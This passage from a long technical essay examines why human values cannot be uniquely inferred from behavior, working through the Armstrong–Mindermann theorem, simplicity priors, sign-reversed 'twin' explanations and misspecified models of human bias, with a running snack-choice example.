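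Each row adds up to 20, so no plan can keep both regrets below 10. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a similar example in which an agent can move between two states, only one of which has any value. If the agent doesn't know which one, alternating between them is the best it can do in the worst case, and it loses half of the attainable value whichever state is the valuable one.

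Like the two-world bound of Alpay and Alpay, this result concerns the worst case and doesn't depend on how capable the AI is. An AI that settles on one reward function and maximizes it, as a typical IRL system does, risks the full loss of 20. Hedging reduces the worst-case loss to 10 but makes that loss certain, and an assistant that split every decision between what someone wants and the opposite would be useless.

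### Why more environments don't settle it

When Maya was noisily rational and the learner knew β, moving her colleagues to another building was enough to show whether she loved cake or sought company. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied such experiments for a perfectly rational person. They call an ambiguity *representational* if it would remain in every environment, as when one reward function is a rescaled copy of another, and *experimental* if behavior in some other environment would resolve it. They proved that a learner that can choose the environments freely needs only a small, logarithmic number of them to remove experimental ambiguity. No experiment can rule out a reward of zero everywhere, so Amin and Singh don't require a learner to detect it.

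A simple case shows why a few experiments can reveal so much. Suppose Maya is perfectly rational and values cake at 1, fruit at 0.6 and no snack at 0. The learner offers her a choice between fruit for certain and a gamble that gives her cake with probability q and nothing otherwise. She takes the gamble whenever q is above 0.6. Each answer lets the learner halve the range of possible values for fruit, so ten offers locate the value to within about 0.001.

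Now suppose that Maya values cake at −1, fruit at −0.6 and no snack at 0, and that she always takes the worse option. The gamble is worth −q to her, so she takes it over fruit whenever q is above 0.6. She answers every offer as the rational Maya does, so after ten offers the learner knows the size of fruit's value very precisely but not whether it is positive or negative.

The experiments work on a rational person because the learner knows in advance what someone with each reward function would do, but the learner doesn't know this when the person's planner is unknown. The pairs (p, R) and (−p, −R) make identical predictions in every environment because the minus signs cancel. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore add a third kind of ambiguity to Amin and Singh's two, one that watching the person in more environments may not resolve.

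More environments can still help a learner that knows most of the planner. Swapping the plates, for example, distinguished a Maya who loves cake from one who takes whatever is nearest, because the learner knew that the only possible bias was toward the nearest plate. How much of the planner the learner needs to know is a separate question. Cao and colleagues' theorem about people with different discount factors requires the learner to know those factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) drops this requirement and works out which combinations of reward function and discount factors remain compatible with the observed behavior.

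### Is the theorem trivial?

Armstrong and Mindermann call their proof of Theorem 1 trivial. It relies on a planner that ignores what the person wants, which does not plausibly describe anyone. Everitt and colleagues call their result unsurprising, because if every kind of corruption is possible, the observed reward has effectively no connection to the true one.

The paper's reviewers raised similar doubts. NIPS (2018), the machine learning conference now called NeurIPS, published three reviews. One reviewer praised the generality of the setup and thought the results gave a theoretical reason to study human irrationality more closely. Another thought the paper supported its strong claims with few facts, and noted that it included no humans performing a task. This reviewer added that ambiguity in reward functions was already well known and that existing methods perform well despite it.

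The third reviewer objected that Everitt and colleagues had already proved the no-free-lunch result, with reward corruption in place of the planner, so extending it to human preferences had taken little work. After reading the authors' reply, the reviewer raised the paper's score but still advised putting less emphasis on this theorem and more on the argument that preferring simple explanations doesn't help.

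The reviewers seem right that the theorem is easy to prove and mostly not new. But it shows that any conclusion about a person's values depends on which planners the learner has excluded, and people who cite the paper sometimes leave this out. For example, *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) cites it for the claim that preferences cannot be inferred from behavior alone. That is correct for a learner that assumes nothing about the planner, but hardly anyone proposes to build such a learner.

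### How much depends on which planners the learner excludes

Excluding the absurd planners doesn't solve the problem, because a handful of ordinary ones is enough to cause it. Here are four planners, each of which either follows Maya's preference or goes against it in each state:

| How Maya chooses | What she prefers alone | What she prefers in company |
|---|---|---|
| She always takes what she prefers | Cake | Fruit |
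| She never takes what she prefers | Fruit | Cake |
| She gives in to temptation when alone | Fruit | Fruit |
| She hides her tastes in company | Cake | Cake |

All four produce the same behavior, and together they cover every combination of preferences. A learner that allows only the first can infer which snack Maya prefers in each state, but one that allows all four can't infer her preference in either.

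It seems safe to exclude a Maya who never takes what she prefers, since such a person could hardly function. But the last two rows describe the twins from before. An assistant that can bring only one kind of snack needs to know which twin Maya is, and general knowledge about people isn't strong evidence for either.

A commenter on Armstrong's post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* argued that many natural assumptions would exclude most harmful candidate reward functions. For example, someone who makes a sandwich with a kitchen knife, when they could have injured themselves with it, presumably didn't want to be injured. Armstrong agreed that particular reward functions are easy to reject this way. But he replied that so many would remain that adding enough examples to single out the right one would amount to writing it by hand. He also suspected that the commenter's simple constraints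 would be tricky to state explicitly.

In one example from the post, all the candidates are fairly natural. An agent keeps pressing one button. If an outsider presses a button marked X, the agent switches to a second button, and if the outsider presses X again, it switches back. The learner knows the agent's complete algorithm. Perhaps the agent always wanted to press the first button, and X works like coercive brain surgery. Perhaps it always wanted to press the second, and X frees it from an annoying social obligation. Or perhaps X changes what it enjoys. The learner could rule out two of these only by deciding what counts as interference with a person and what counts as a change in what the person wants.

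Even a learner that excludes every irrational planner may be unable to tell which of two opposite values a person holds, because a planner also contains the person's beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confident play, that he holds the one hand that beats hers. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation, and calling is rational under both. The learner could distinguish them by watching Alice play when she knows Bob's cards, but only if it assumes that she acts sensibly on what she knows.

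The choice among reasonable planners also affects how much a learner can find out. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers people who are still discovering what they like, such as someone trying out film genres. If the learner assumes only that the person's average regret per choice shrinks toward zero over time, it can do nearly as well as the person by always guessing that they most value whatever they did last. But under this assumption, no method is guaranteed to recover how much better one option is than another, because someone who settles on thrillers might do so whether thrillers are slightly better for them or much better.

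Suppose instead that the person is noisily rational with a known β, and that their own estimates of what they like converge on the truth. The frequencies of their choices then also reveal how much more they like one option than another. Both assumptions exclude someone who always does what is worst by their own values, so they rule out one of the twins before any behavior is observed.

A learner can also rule out planners using cases where someone already knows the reward function. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a model on examples of behavior paired with the rewards behind them, so that it learns to infer rewards without an explicit theory of human error. The model performs almost as well as possible on an existing benchmark of suboptimal behavior. Such data can distinguish the twins. If an experimenter knows that Maya's reward function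 is R and sees her follow p(R), the experimenter can rule out the planner −p, unless p produces the same policy from R and −R.

The method depends on people behaving the same way in the training examples as they do later. An experimenter could pay Maya to collect red tokens and study how she does it, but would have to assume that she wants the money. To use the results to interpret her snack choices, the experimenter would also have to assume that she chooses food the way she collects tokens.

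### Forced choices between incomparable options

A person's choices can look noisy even if she makes no mistakes. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) consider a person who judges options on two scales, such as taste and health, and has no fixed rate for trading one against the other. If one option is better on taste and the other on health, she finds them incomparable. When she has to choose anyway, she weights taste by w and health by 1 − w, and w varies from one occasion to the next.

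Let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the advantages of option x over option y on the two scales, let t be the average weight on the first scale, and let s measure how steady the weight is. Benavoli and colleagues draw w from a beta distribution, and show that when s is large, the probability that she picks x is approximately

Φ( [tΔ₁ + (1 − t)Δ₂] / [τ|Δ₁ − Δ₂|] ), where τ² = t(1 − t)/s

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A person with a single scale and normally distributed noise has a choice rule of the same form, with the weighted advantage in the numerator and the amount of noise in the denominator.

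Suppose cake beats fruit by 10 on taste, and fruit beats cake by 9 on health. Maya weighs the two equally on average, and s is 100, which keeps the weight between about 0.4 and 0.6 on most days. The weighted advantage of cake is 0.5 and the apparent noise is 0.05 × 19 = 0.95, so she takes cake on 70% of days (Φ(0.53)), which matches her original record. A learner that assumes noisy rationality will conclude that she slightly prefers cake and makes a mistake on three days in ten, but in this model she makes no mistakes, because she has no overall preference between the two.

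A learner can detect this kind of planner because the apparent noise depends on the options. Suppose one apple beats another by 0.5 on both taste and health. The weighted advantage is again 0.5, but the noise is zero, so Maya always takes the better apple. A model with constant noise, fitted to her choices between cake and fruit, would predict that she takes it only 70% of the time. A learner that compares both kinds of choices could notice the difference if it considers incomparability as a possibility.

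Mistaking incomparability for error can affect whether an AI consults the person. Benavoli and colleagues analyze an assistant that can act on its own, do nothing or defer to the person. If the assistant is certain of her values and considers her choices noisy, deferring is never its best option, since she might choose wrongly. If she is rational except that she finds some options incomparable, and she can report this, deferring is no worse than acting or doing nothing.

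Benavoli and colleagues point out that the people who supply preference data for language models usually have to pick one of two answers, and they conclude that current alignment procedures are flawed from the start. Their result shows that forced choices can produce apparent noise, but not how much of the inconsistency in real preference data comes from them. Developers could begin to measure this by letting people say that they cannot compare the two answers.

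## Does preferring the simplest explanation solve the problem?

In every field, more than one explanation fits the data, and learners usually choose among them by preferring simple ones. If Maya has taken cake on each of the last 100 days, "she always takes cake" fits the record, but so does "she takes cake for 100 days and fruit from then on." *No free lunch* theorems show that a learner that considers every possible sequence of choices equally likely can't learn anything about day 101 from the first 100. A learner that expects the world to be fairly simple can favor the first rule, because the second also has to specify when the change comes.

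Theorem 1, that every reward function is compatible with every policy, is a result of the same kind, and its proof relies on a planner that looks contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler explanations doesn't help, because the contrived explanations are very short and the sensible one, which people would accept as a fair account of someone's values and errors, is probably longer. Armstrong writes that he initially thought a preference for simplicity might help.

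### Measuring simplicity

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that outputs it. A million digits that repeat 01 have low complexity, since a short loop prints them. A million coin tosses almost always have a complexity of about a million bits, since no program much shorter than the full list of results can output them. A *simplicity prior* gives an explanation with complexity K a starting weight proportional to 2^−K, so each extra bit halves the weight.

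Preferring the simplest explanation works well for prediction, even if the truth isn't the simplest candidate. Suppose the true explanation is 30 bits longer than a rival, so the starting odds are about a billion to one against it. If the rival gives each day's events half the probability that the true explanation gives them, the odds are even after 30 days and increasingly favor the true explanation after that. But compatible planner-reward pairs all give the same probability to everything the person does, so observing more behavior can't correct the starting odds between them.

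Those odds depend on the programming language. An object's complexity differs between two languages by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between them, but this constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann note that someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is the single symbol 0 and every other pair is extremely long. Sunehag and Hutter, in *Intelligence as inference or forcing Occam on the world*, call the choice of language arbitrary and propose that an agent learn one in which good programs are short. An agent can do this if it can see how well its programs perform, but a learner of values would first have to know which explanations are good.

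### Why the contrived pairs are short

Armstrong and Mindermann limit their claims to "reasonable" languages, which they define using six operations:

- apply a planner to a reward function to get a policy
- turn a policy into the indifferent planner, which always returns that policy
- turn a policy into R_π, the reward for following it
- pair a planner with a reward of zero everywhere
- pair a reward function with the greedy planner
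- reverse the signs of a planner and its reward function

Each needs only a few lines in an ordinary programming language. The greedy planner, for instance, is a loop that keeps track of the best action so far.

A program can chain these operations to convert any compatible pair into a contrived one. For example, it can start with the true account of Maya, apply her planner to her reward function to get her policy, turn that policy into the indifferent planner, and add a reward of zero. Similar chains produce the greedy and anti-greedy pairs. A language is *c-reasonable* if each of these chains, and the sign reversal alone, adds at most c bits to the complexity of any pair.

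Proposition 7 is that in such a language, all three contrived pairs are at most c bits more complex than the simplest compatible pair, because a program can convert the simplest pair into any of the three using at most c more bits.

According to Proposition 8, any compatible pair (p, R) and its twin (−p, −R) differ in length by at most c bits, because reversing the signs of either pair produces the other and adds at most c bits.

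Both proofs are correct, but they follow almost directly from the definition of a reasonable language. They don't establish how large c is for any actual language, and the paper leaves this to intuition. A NIPS reviewer raised a similar problem with the submitted version, which proved that the contrived pairs were among a set of simplest pairs whose size grew exponentially with a constant. The result would mean little if the constant was large, so the reviewer asked for an upper bound.

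### How much difference do a few bits make?

Armstrong and Mindermann call two complexities comparable if they differ by at most c bits. But c bits can change the starting odds by a factor of 2^c. Just five extra characters of code, at eight bits each, would change the odds by a factor of about a trillion.

Proposition 7 therefore doesn't show that a simplicity prior would favor a contrived pair. Suppose the sensible account of Maya takes 1,000 bits, and turning a program for her behavior into the indifferent pair takes another 20. These lengths are invented, but the comparison doesn't depend on them:

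| | The sensible pair is the shortest way to generate her behavior | Another program generates it in 900 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible pair | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits |
| Indifferent pair | 1,020 bits | 920 bits |
| Starting odds | About a million to one for the sensible pair | About 10^24 to one against the sensible pair |

The proposition holds in both columns, but a learner that follows the prior would be right in one and wrong in the other, and highly confident in both.

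The problem with the twins is harder to escape. Here are two short descriptions of a Maya who always takes cake:

- She picks the option with the *highest* value, where cake is 1 and fruit is 0.
- She picks the option with the *lowest* value, where cake is 0 and fruit is 1.

The second description is the twin of the first, with a constant added that doesn't affect any choice. An assistant that maximizes the inferred reward function would bring Maya cake under the first description and fruit under the second. The prior favors the first if the language's command for finding a maximum is slightly shorter than its command for finding a minimum, and the second if it is slightly longer. Even a difference large enough to decide between them reflects the design of the language and provides no evidence about Maya.

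A learner could assume that people usually choose what is better by their own values. This assumption takes very little information to state, but it is normative. It also fails to distinguish some twins. In the earlier example, the Maya who gives in to temptation when alone and the Maya who hides her tastes in company each follow their own preference half the time, so the assumption favors neither.

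### Is the sensible pair longer than it needs to be?

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that, in a reasonable language, a sensible pair is much more complex than the simplest compatible pair (Conjecture 9). Whether a simplicity prior would favor the contrived pairs depends on this claim. They don't prove it, and they doubt it would be easy to formalize, because a precise definition of "sensible" would nearly solve the original problem.

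Their main argument is that a sensible planner-reward pair has to specify much more than a contrived one. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, an example of *anchoring*. A full account of these people's values has to include the size of this effect for each person and product, and explain why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. More generally, every planner-reward pair implies how far the person falls short of their own values in each situation. For a sensible pair, this information is a long list of errors, but for the contrived pairs it is trivial, because the person either never makes a mistake or always does.

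They also argue that this catalogue depends on who compiles it. In one study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behavior. People disagree about the rational answer to the *Allais paradox*, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate the standard theory of rational choice, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. The order of survey questions also affects how people describe their values. Specifying one sensible pair therefore requires specifying whose judgment it reflects and under what circumstances. This extra information isn't needed to reproduce the behavior.

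The paper's last argument is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer values from behavior and haven't found one.

### Would the same argument defeat physics?

One critic of the paper replied that if this reasoning showed that simplicity can't identify someone's values, it would also show that simplicity can't identify the laws of nature, which few philosophers of science would accept. Physicists explain events by combining initial conditions with laws, much as Armstrong and Mindermann explain behavior by combining a reward function with a planner. Physics has contrived pairs too. The initial conditions could be an empty void, with a single law stating that everything that has ever happened will happen. Or the initial conditions could be the entire history of the world, with laws that do nothing. Given any program that produces the world's history, either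 pair takes only a little more code. The true laws and conditions are complicated and contain more information than the history, and physicists haven't finished finding them.

The critic then proposed that the sensible pair might be the shortest way to generate the person's behavior, as in the left column of the table. Propositions 7 and 8 are consistent with this. If the critic is right, the contrived pairs are longer, because each has to contain the sensible pair to work out what the person does, plus extra code.

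On this view, the complexity of human bias is irrelevant. A brain acting in a varied world produces complicated behavior, so every program for that behavior is long. The question is whether the sensible pair is longer than the other pairs. The sensible pair contains more information than the behavior, but that does not necessarily make it longer. A program that prints a million digits of pi contains more information than the digits, since it includes one particular method of calculating them, but it is far shorter than they are.

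Defenders of the paper replied that the sensible pair has to generate both the behavior and the catalogue of errors, so it must be longer than a program for the behavior alone, unless some short program can derive the catalogue from the behavior. They counted the failure to find such a program as evidence that none exists. The critic replied that they were assuming what they needed to prove. The NIPS reviewer had at first objected that the paper didn't justify a similar assumption, but found the authors' later explanation convincing.

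The critic seems right about this step, because a short program can be impossible to run in practice. A short program could take a person's complete policy and try every possible planner-reward pair, in order of length, until one reproduces the policy. If the critic's hypothesis is true, it would output the sensible pair, from which the catalogue follows. Nobody has had a complete policy or enough computing power to run this search, so past failures are little evidence of whether it would succeed.

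The argument from disagreement is stronger. If two people would accept accounts of Maya's values that differ in length, at most one of those accounts can be the shortest. Someone who thinks simplicity is sufficient has to say that the person who accepts the longer account is wrong about Maya because that account takes a longer program to write.

### Where the analogy with physics breaks down

Another participant in the exchange pointed out that prediction doesn't require splitting a program into parts. A physicist can predict what will happen next with any short program that fits the past, however its code divides into laws and conditions. But an AI can't maximize someone's reward function without identifying which part of the program represents it.

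The critic responded that physicists need the split to answer counterfactual questions, such as what would have happened if someone had posted nuclear launch codes on the internet. If the only law is that history happens as it did, nothing would have changed. The other participant accepted that simplicity alone might fail here too. A third suggested that a good predictor could answer such questions without any split, by treating the hypothetical event as its next observation and predicting what follows.

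Physicists can also test a proposed split by setting up new conditions and seeing whether the same laws still hold, but nobody can give Maya a new reward function and watch the same planner act on it.

Sign reversal is another difference between physics and inferring values. Physicists could reverse the signs of some quantities and adjust the laws to match. Every prediction would stay the same, and so would every answer to a counterfactual question, as long as people knew the convention. By the test of Skalse and colleagues, this ambiguity is harmless. The sign-reversed twin of a planner-reward pair also makes the same predictions as the original, but an AI that maximizes the twin's reward function would do the opposite of what the person wants.

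The participants also disagreed about how likely the sensible pair is to be the shortest. If there are N ways to divide a person's behavior into planner and reward, all of similar complexity, and how sensible a pair is has no relation to its length, then the sensible pair has only about a 1 in N chance of being the shortest. The critic answered that most rivals would be longer because they would be the sensible pair with something added. This is true of rivals made by modifying the sensible pair, but not of programs that generate behavior in some other way.

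If the universe runs on simple laws, there is some reason to expect a link between simplicity and truth in physics. But the participant who made the 1-in-N argument would be astonished if people had a reward function in their heads that they try to maximize and that drives what they do. The critic partly agreed, and expected a mature theory of the mind to contain many components, with people debating which of them an AI should serve and which it should improve on. If so, the shortest program for Maya's behavior probably isn't divided into a planner and a reward. This seems a better reason to believe Conjecture 9 than those in the paper. The critic also suspected that simplicity would not be enough to solve the problem.

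Excluding the three contrived pairs by name takes only two bits of information, but it doesn't help much because near-copies would remain. One near-copy combines the indifferent planner with a zero reward function when Maya is alone, and the greedy planner with R_π when she has company. Armstrong expects many of the remaining candidates to be simpler than the right one.

### Counting running time

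The shortest program that reproduces someone's behavior may be extremely slow. One critic imagined a universe with simple laws whose inhabitants simulate ours and write down a person's policy in giant letters. A short program could run that universe until the letters appear and then read them. For a finite mind, a measure of simplicity that also counts computing time seems more appropriate.

Armstrong and Mindermann consider two such measures in an appendix. One, called Kt, adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length, and the other, KT, adds the running time itself. Both seem to penalize the greedy pair. To find the action with the highest reward under R_π, the greedy planner has to check every action, running the person's whole policy each time. With 1,000 possible actions, this takes about 1,000 times as long as running the policy once, which adds about 10 bits under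 Kt and far more under KT.

The indifferent pair has no such problem, since it runs the policy once and doesn't use the reward. The greedy pair can avoid the penalty if planners are allowed to read a reward function's code. Because the code only compares each action with a policy, the planner can extract that policy and run it once. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that Proposition 7 then extends to both measures. Like the original, the extended proposition shows only that the contrived pairs are close to the minimum, so the sensible pair could still be the simplest when running time counts.

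They also reject three other proposals. Limiting only the complexity of the reward function does not rule out the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero, and limiting only the complexity of the planner does not rule out the greedy pair. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex rules out all three contrived pairs, but not hybrids that divide the complexity between them.

Machine learning developers rarely measure program length. They favor simple models through *regularization*, such as by penalizing large weights in a neural network. Rohin Shah, who introduced Armstrong's post when it was republished, noted that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly cover regularization in general. He thought the proof still suggested that regularization would fail too.

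### Looking for goals that are simpler than the behavior

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of a research program on the mathematics of intelligent agents, argues against Armstrong and Mindermann that behavior alone can be enough to attribute goals to an agent. It accepts that any policy is optimal under a reward for following it, so optimality by itself can't identify a goal.

One way to exclude such rewards is to look for a goal that is much simpler than the behavior needed to achieve it. Let the cost of a policy or a goal be the length of its program plus a charge for the computing time and memory it uses. A person's behavior shows intelligence of at least g in pursuing a goal U if every policy π′ that does at least as well by U satisfies

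cost(π′) ≥ cost(U) + (complexity of the person's beliefs) + g

If a chess grandmaster's goal is to win, g is large, because the rules for winning are short but any program that wins as often is long or needs a lot of computing power. If the goal is instead to make exactly the moves that the grandmaster makes, g is about zero, because the goal takes about as long to describe as the policy itself. If the goal is to lose, g is negative, because the grandmaster is terrible at losing, and a program that resigns on the first move does better with almost no code or computation. In this case the measure excludes both the contrived explanation and the twin.

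It can do so because it goes beyond preferring simplicity and assumes that people are good at getting what they want. That assumption is reasonable for a grandmaster playing chess, but it doesn't help with Maya's snacks, because no goal could be much simpler than "always take cake." The researcher who proposed this measure also conjectured that when behavior is intelligent enough, every goal that fits it well recommends nearly the same actions, but later thought that the first formal statement of the conjecture was probably false.

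A commenter on Armstrong's post similarly suggested that the reward function should be simple and the planner effective at achieving it. The commenter noticed that this tends to pick out simple goals that people pursue only as a means to something else. Someone who works long hours to pay for a child's education might appear to want money for its own sake. Another participant asked what would happen if human actions, for reasons nobody understands yet, were making a dystopian future more likely than random actions would. A learner designed to assume that people are effective could infer that they wanted the dystopia.

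The critic who made the comparison with physics gave a more ordinary example. Someone says they care about the poor but gives only small amounts, in public, to ineffective charities. They may care and have several biases that explain this pattern, or they may just want their friends to think they care. The second explanation is simpler and treats the person as more competent, so both criteria favor it, and the critic was inclined to accept it. But a disorganized person who cares about the poor and is easily swayed by friends could give in exactly the same way. An assistant that relied on the simpler explanation would help that person look generous.

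## What happens when a learner assumes a particular kind of human error?

If simplicity can't separate what people want from what they get wrong, a learner has to assume something about how people err. Many companies already do this when they treat clicks as preferences. Suppose a video platform offers a user gossip clips and history lectures, and the user taps gossip 75% of the time. A platform that assumes noisy rationality will conclude that the user prefers gossip and show more of it. But suppose the same user picks lectures 75% of the time when choosing videos for the next day. They may be giving in to temptation when they tap, or their plans may reflect the person they would like to be. The platform will reach opposite conclusions about the user's taste depending on which choice it treats as the mistake.

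The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and co-authors call such cases *inversion problems*. The platform observes clicks but has to infer the user's state of mind from them, and predicting clicks more accurately doesn't accomplish this. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. An algorithm could predict each time this person smokes and still be wrong about what they value.

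A model of human choice is *misspecified* if it differs from how people choose. Every practical model is misspecified to some degree, so it matters how much a better model helps a learner and how badly a wrong one misleads it.

### Modeling temptation and false beliefs

Evans and colleagues built a learner that allows for both hyperbolic discounting and false beliefs about the world. It infers the person's values, their beliefs, how steeply they discount, how noisily they choose, and whether their discounting is naive, sophisticated or consistent over time. It starts with uniform probabilities over a limited range of possibilities, then uses Bayes' rule to work out which combinations best explain a few observed choices.

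In one example, someone walks through a small grid of streets to find a meal. Each restaurant has an immediate payoff and a delayed one, so donuts can be tempting at close range even if the vegetarian cafe is worth more overall. On one trip, the walker takes the shortest route to the cafe, but passes a donut shop and goes in. A simple preference for donuts doesn't explain this, because the walker could have gone to an identical donut shop closer to the start. The learner concludes that the walker is either very noisy or naive about temptation. If the walker is naive, they must value the cafe more than donuts, but not by enough to resist when the donuts are near.

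In another episode, the walker reaches the cafe by a longer route that avoids the donut shop. They may have foreseen that the donuts would tempt them. A learner that doesn't assume the walker knows what is open could instead suppose that the walker was heading for a noodle shop, found it closed and settled for the cafe.

In three episodes, the walker chooses donuts twice and the cafe once, yet the learner gives a 59% probability that the walker prefers the cafe. A version that doesn't allow for temptation infers a preference for donuts and has to treat the trip to the cafe as noise.

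Evans and colleagues then asked 50 people the same question, and 54% thought the walker preferred the cafe. The paper presents this as agreement with the learner, but random guessing would produce about the same result. A separate experiment with 120 people gives better evidence of agreement. Participants rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of the first route and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of the second, although they had already seen two episodes suggesting that the walker liked the cafe. These experiments can show that the learner interprets behavior much as people do, but not that either interpretation is correct. Evans and colleagues say that finding a standard other than human judgment is a priority.

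### Learning the errors from data

A programmer may design a learner to account for temptation and false beliefs but leave out the error a person actually makes. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, a common error known as the *planning fallacy*. A learner whose only model of human error is hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. An assistant acting on this inference might delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

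Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner from behavior. This is impossible without assumptions, by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, so they assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. That assumption doesn't rule out the twin with opposite values, so they also tried assuming either that people are close to optimal or that the learner knows the true reward function for some of the tasks.

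Their test used simulated people moving through random mazes of 14 by 14 squares. There were six kinds of planner, including shortsighted, overconfident and naive ones, each with and without random noise. A neural network learned to imitate the planner, and the learner inferred whatever rewards would make the network reproduce the observed behavior. Each version received 8,000 policies. The score is how much of the attainable reward an optimal planner would collect if it pursued the inferred reward function:

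| What the learner assumes about the planner | Average score |
|---|---|
| It is optimal | 67% |
| It is noisily rational | 80% |
| It is unknown, but close to optimal | 86% |
| It is unknown, but 7,000 of the policies come with their true rewards | 90% |
| It is unknown, with neither of these further assumptions | 3% |

The version in the last row learned almost nothing about what the simulated people valued, but it predicted their behavior very well. When the person was optimal, it predicted 72% of their moves in new mazes, compared with 64% for the next best version. This demonstrates the theorem in practice, since the learner found a planner and a reward function that together fit the behavior well but were the wrong ones.

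The neural network also introduced errors. When the person chose optimally, an exact planning algorithm scored 98% and the learned planners scored about 87%. The exact algorithm scored only 9% when the person's choices were noisy. Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning people's biases was smaller than the loss from using an approximate planner, and recommended combining data with what psychologists know about bias.

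Schwarzer and colleagues avoid this loss because their network infers rewards directly from behavior. It performed almost as well as possible on this set of mazes. In another test, a simulated robot arm reached toward the mirror image of the true goal. The network could still infer the goal, because each wrong target corresponded to exactly one right one, and the labeled examples showed which. It also learned to move objects from demonstrations in which the arm only gestured toward the destination. On a scale where 1 means reaching the goal, the resulting behavior scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for an agent trained on the true rewards.

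The method needs a lot of labeled examples. The main experiments used 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 situations labeled with their true reward. With 80 tasks, 100 labels per task and a difficult kind of demonstration, the score for moving objects fell to 0.02. When the labels didn't cover some situations that the trained agent could reach, the network sometimes inferred rewards that the agent could exploit without doing the task. Schwarzer and colleagues had unlimited correct labels because the rewards came from a simulator, but nobody has such labels for most of what people value.

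### Why mistakes can be informative

Noise in a person's choices can help a learner by showing how strongly the person prefers one option to another. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that systematic biases can also make values easier to infer, as long as the learner models the biases correctly.

One experiment simulates a driver merging into traffic. The driver has one of four reward functions, which differ in how much speed matters. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between two cars under all four, so the learner gains only about 0.3% of the information it needs to tell them apart. A driver who plans three steps ahead also merges if speed matters little, but swerves off the road to overtake if it matters a lot. The learner then gains about half the information it needs, because the shortsighted driver's behavior depends more on what they want.

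The effect also appeared in 20 randomly generated environments, where the learner had to choose among 64 reward functions. Chan and colleagues simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including optimism, shortsightedness and an exaggerated sense of control, and varied the strength of each. For seven of the eight, there was at least one strength at which the learner did better after observing 30 actions than it did with a rational person. Many other strengths made inference harder. Still, Chan and colleagues suggest that people might deliberately act shortsightedly when demonstrating a task to a robot.

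The learner in these experiments was given the person's exact bias. When it was instead set to assume noisy rationality, it often did worse than if it had ignored the behavior and kept its initial beliefs. For example, a shortsighted person may walk to a small reward because a larger one is too far away for them to consider. A learner that assumes noisy rationality infers that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the distant one, and becomes more confident of this with every trip.

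The learner didn't need a perfect model to avoid this. When it assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength, in many cases it did much better than when it assumed noisy rationality. It also did better when it confused two forms of shortsightedness, a short planning horizon and steep discounting. This is encouraging because psychologists know more about which biases people have than about how strong they are in a particular person. But all the people were simulated. Chan and colleagues explain that a test on real people would require knowing their true reward functions, which researchers could only infer by making assumptions about the same biases.

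### How far can real behavior depart from the model?

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) doubt that anyone will ever eliminate misspecification outside very narrow domains, because that would require a complete account of how preferences produce behavior, which would answer many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science. They therefore work out exactly how far behavior can depart from each standard model before the inferred reward function goes wrong.

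Schwarzer and colleagues summarize an earlier result by Skalse and Abate about noisy rationality, a model in which people are more likely to take better actions. With unlimited data, a learner that assumes this model will identify the best policies only if people take the best actions most often, because it treats the most common action in each state as the best one. If that action is the best, the learner recommends it even when people make mistakes at very different rates than the model predicts. If not, more data will only make the learner more certain of the wrong answer.

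A wrong discount rate shows how this condition can fail. Suppose Maya enjoys cake more than fruit by 1, but cake leaves her sluggish the next day, which costs her 2. Suppose also that the right discount factor for judging what is good for her is 0.9, so fruit is better overall, since 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8. An assistant knows the cost of sluggishness, assumes that Maya is noisily rational with β = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, and tries to infer how much more she enjoys cake. In fact, she may be less patient than it assumes:

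| Discount factor Maya acts on | Days she takes cake | Inferred enjoyment of cake over fruit (true value 1) | What the assistant orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 31% | 1.0 | Fruit |
| 0.6 | 45% | 1.6 | Fruit |
| 0.4 | 55% | 2.0 | Cake |
| 0.1 | 69% | 2.6 | Cake |

The assistant mistakes impatience for a love of cake, and its estimate is off by twice the error in the discount factor. A gradual increase in the estimate's error can change the assistant's orders abruptly. It orders the right snack as long as Maya takes fruit on most days, but once she takes cake more often than fruit, it orders the wrong snack every time.

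The assistant's model fits Maya's behavior perfectly in every row, so her ordinary choices can't reveal that the model is wrong, but her choices in different circumstances might. Suppose she doesn't mind being sluggish on a holiday. In the last row, the assistant would predict a 93% chance that she takes cake the day before, but the actual chance would be 73%. After enough holidays, the assistant could tell that its model was wrong, although it would still have to work out which part.

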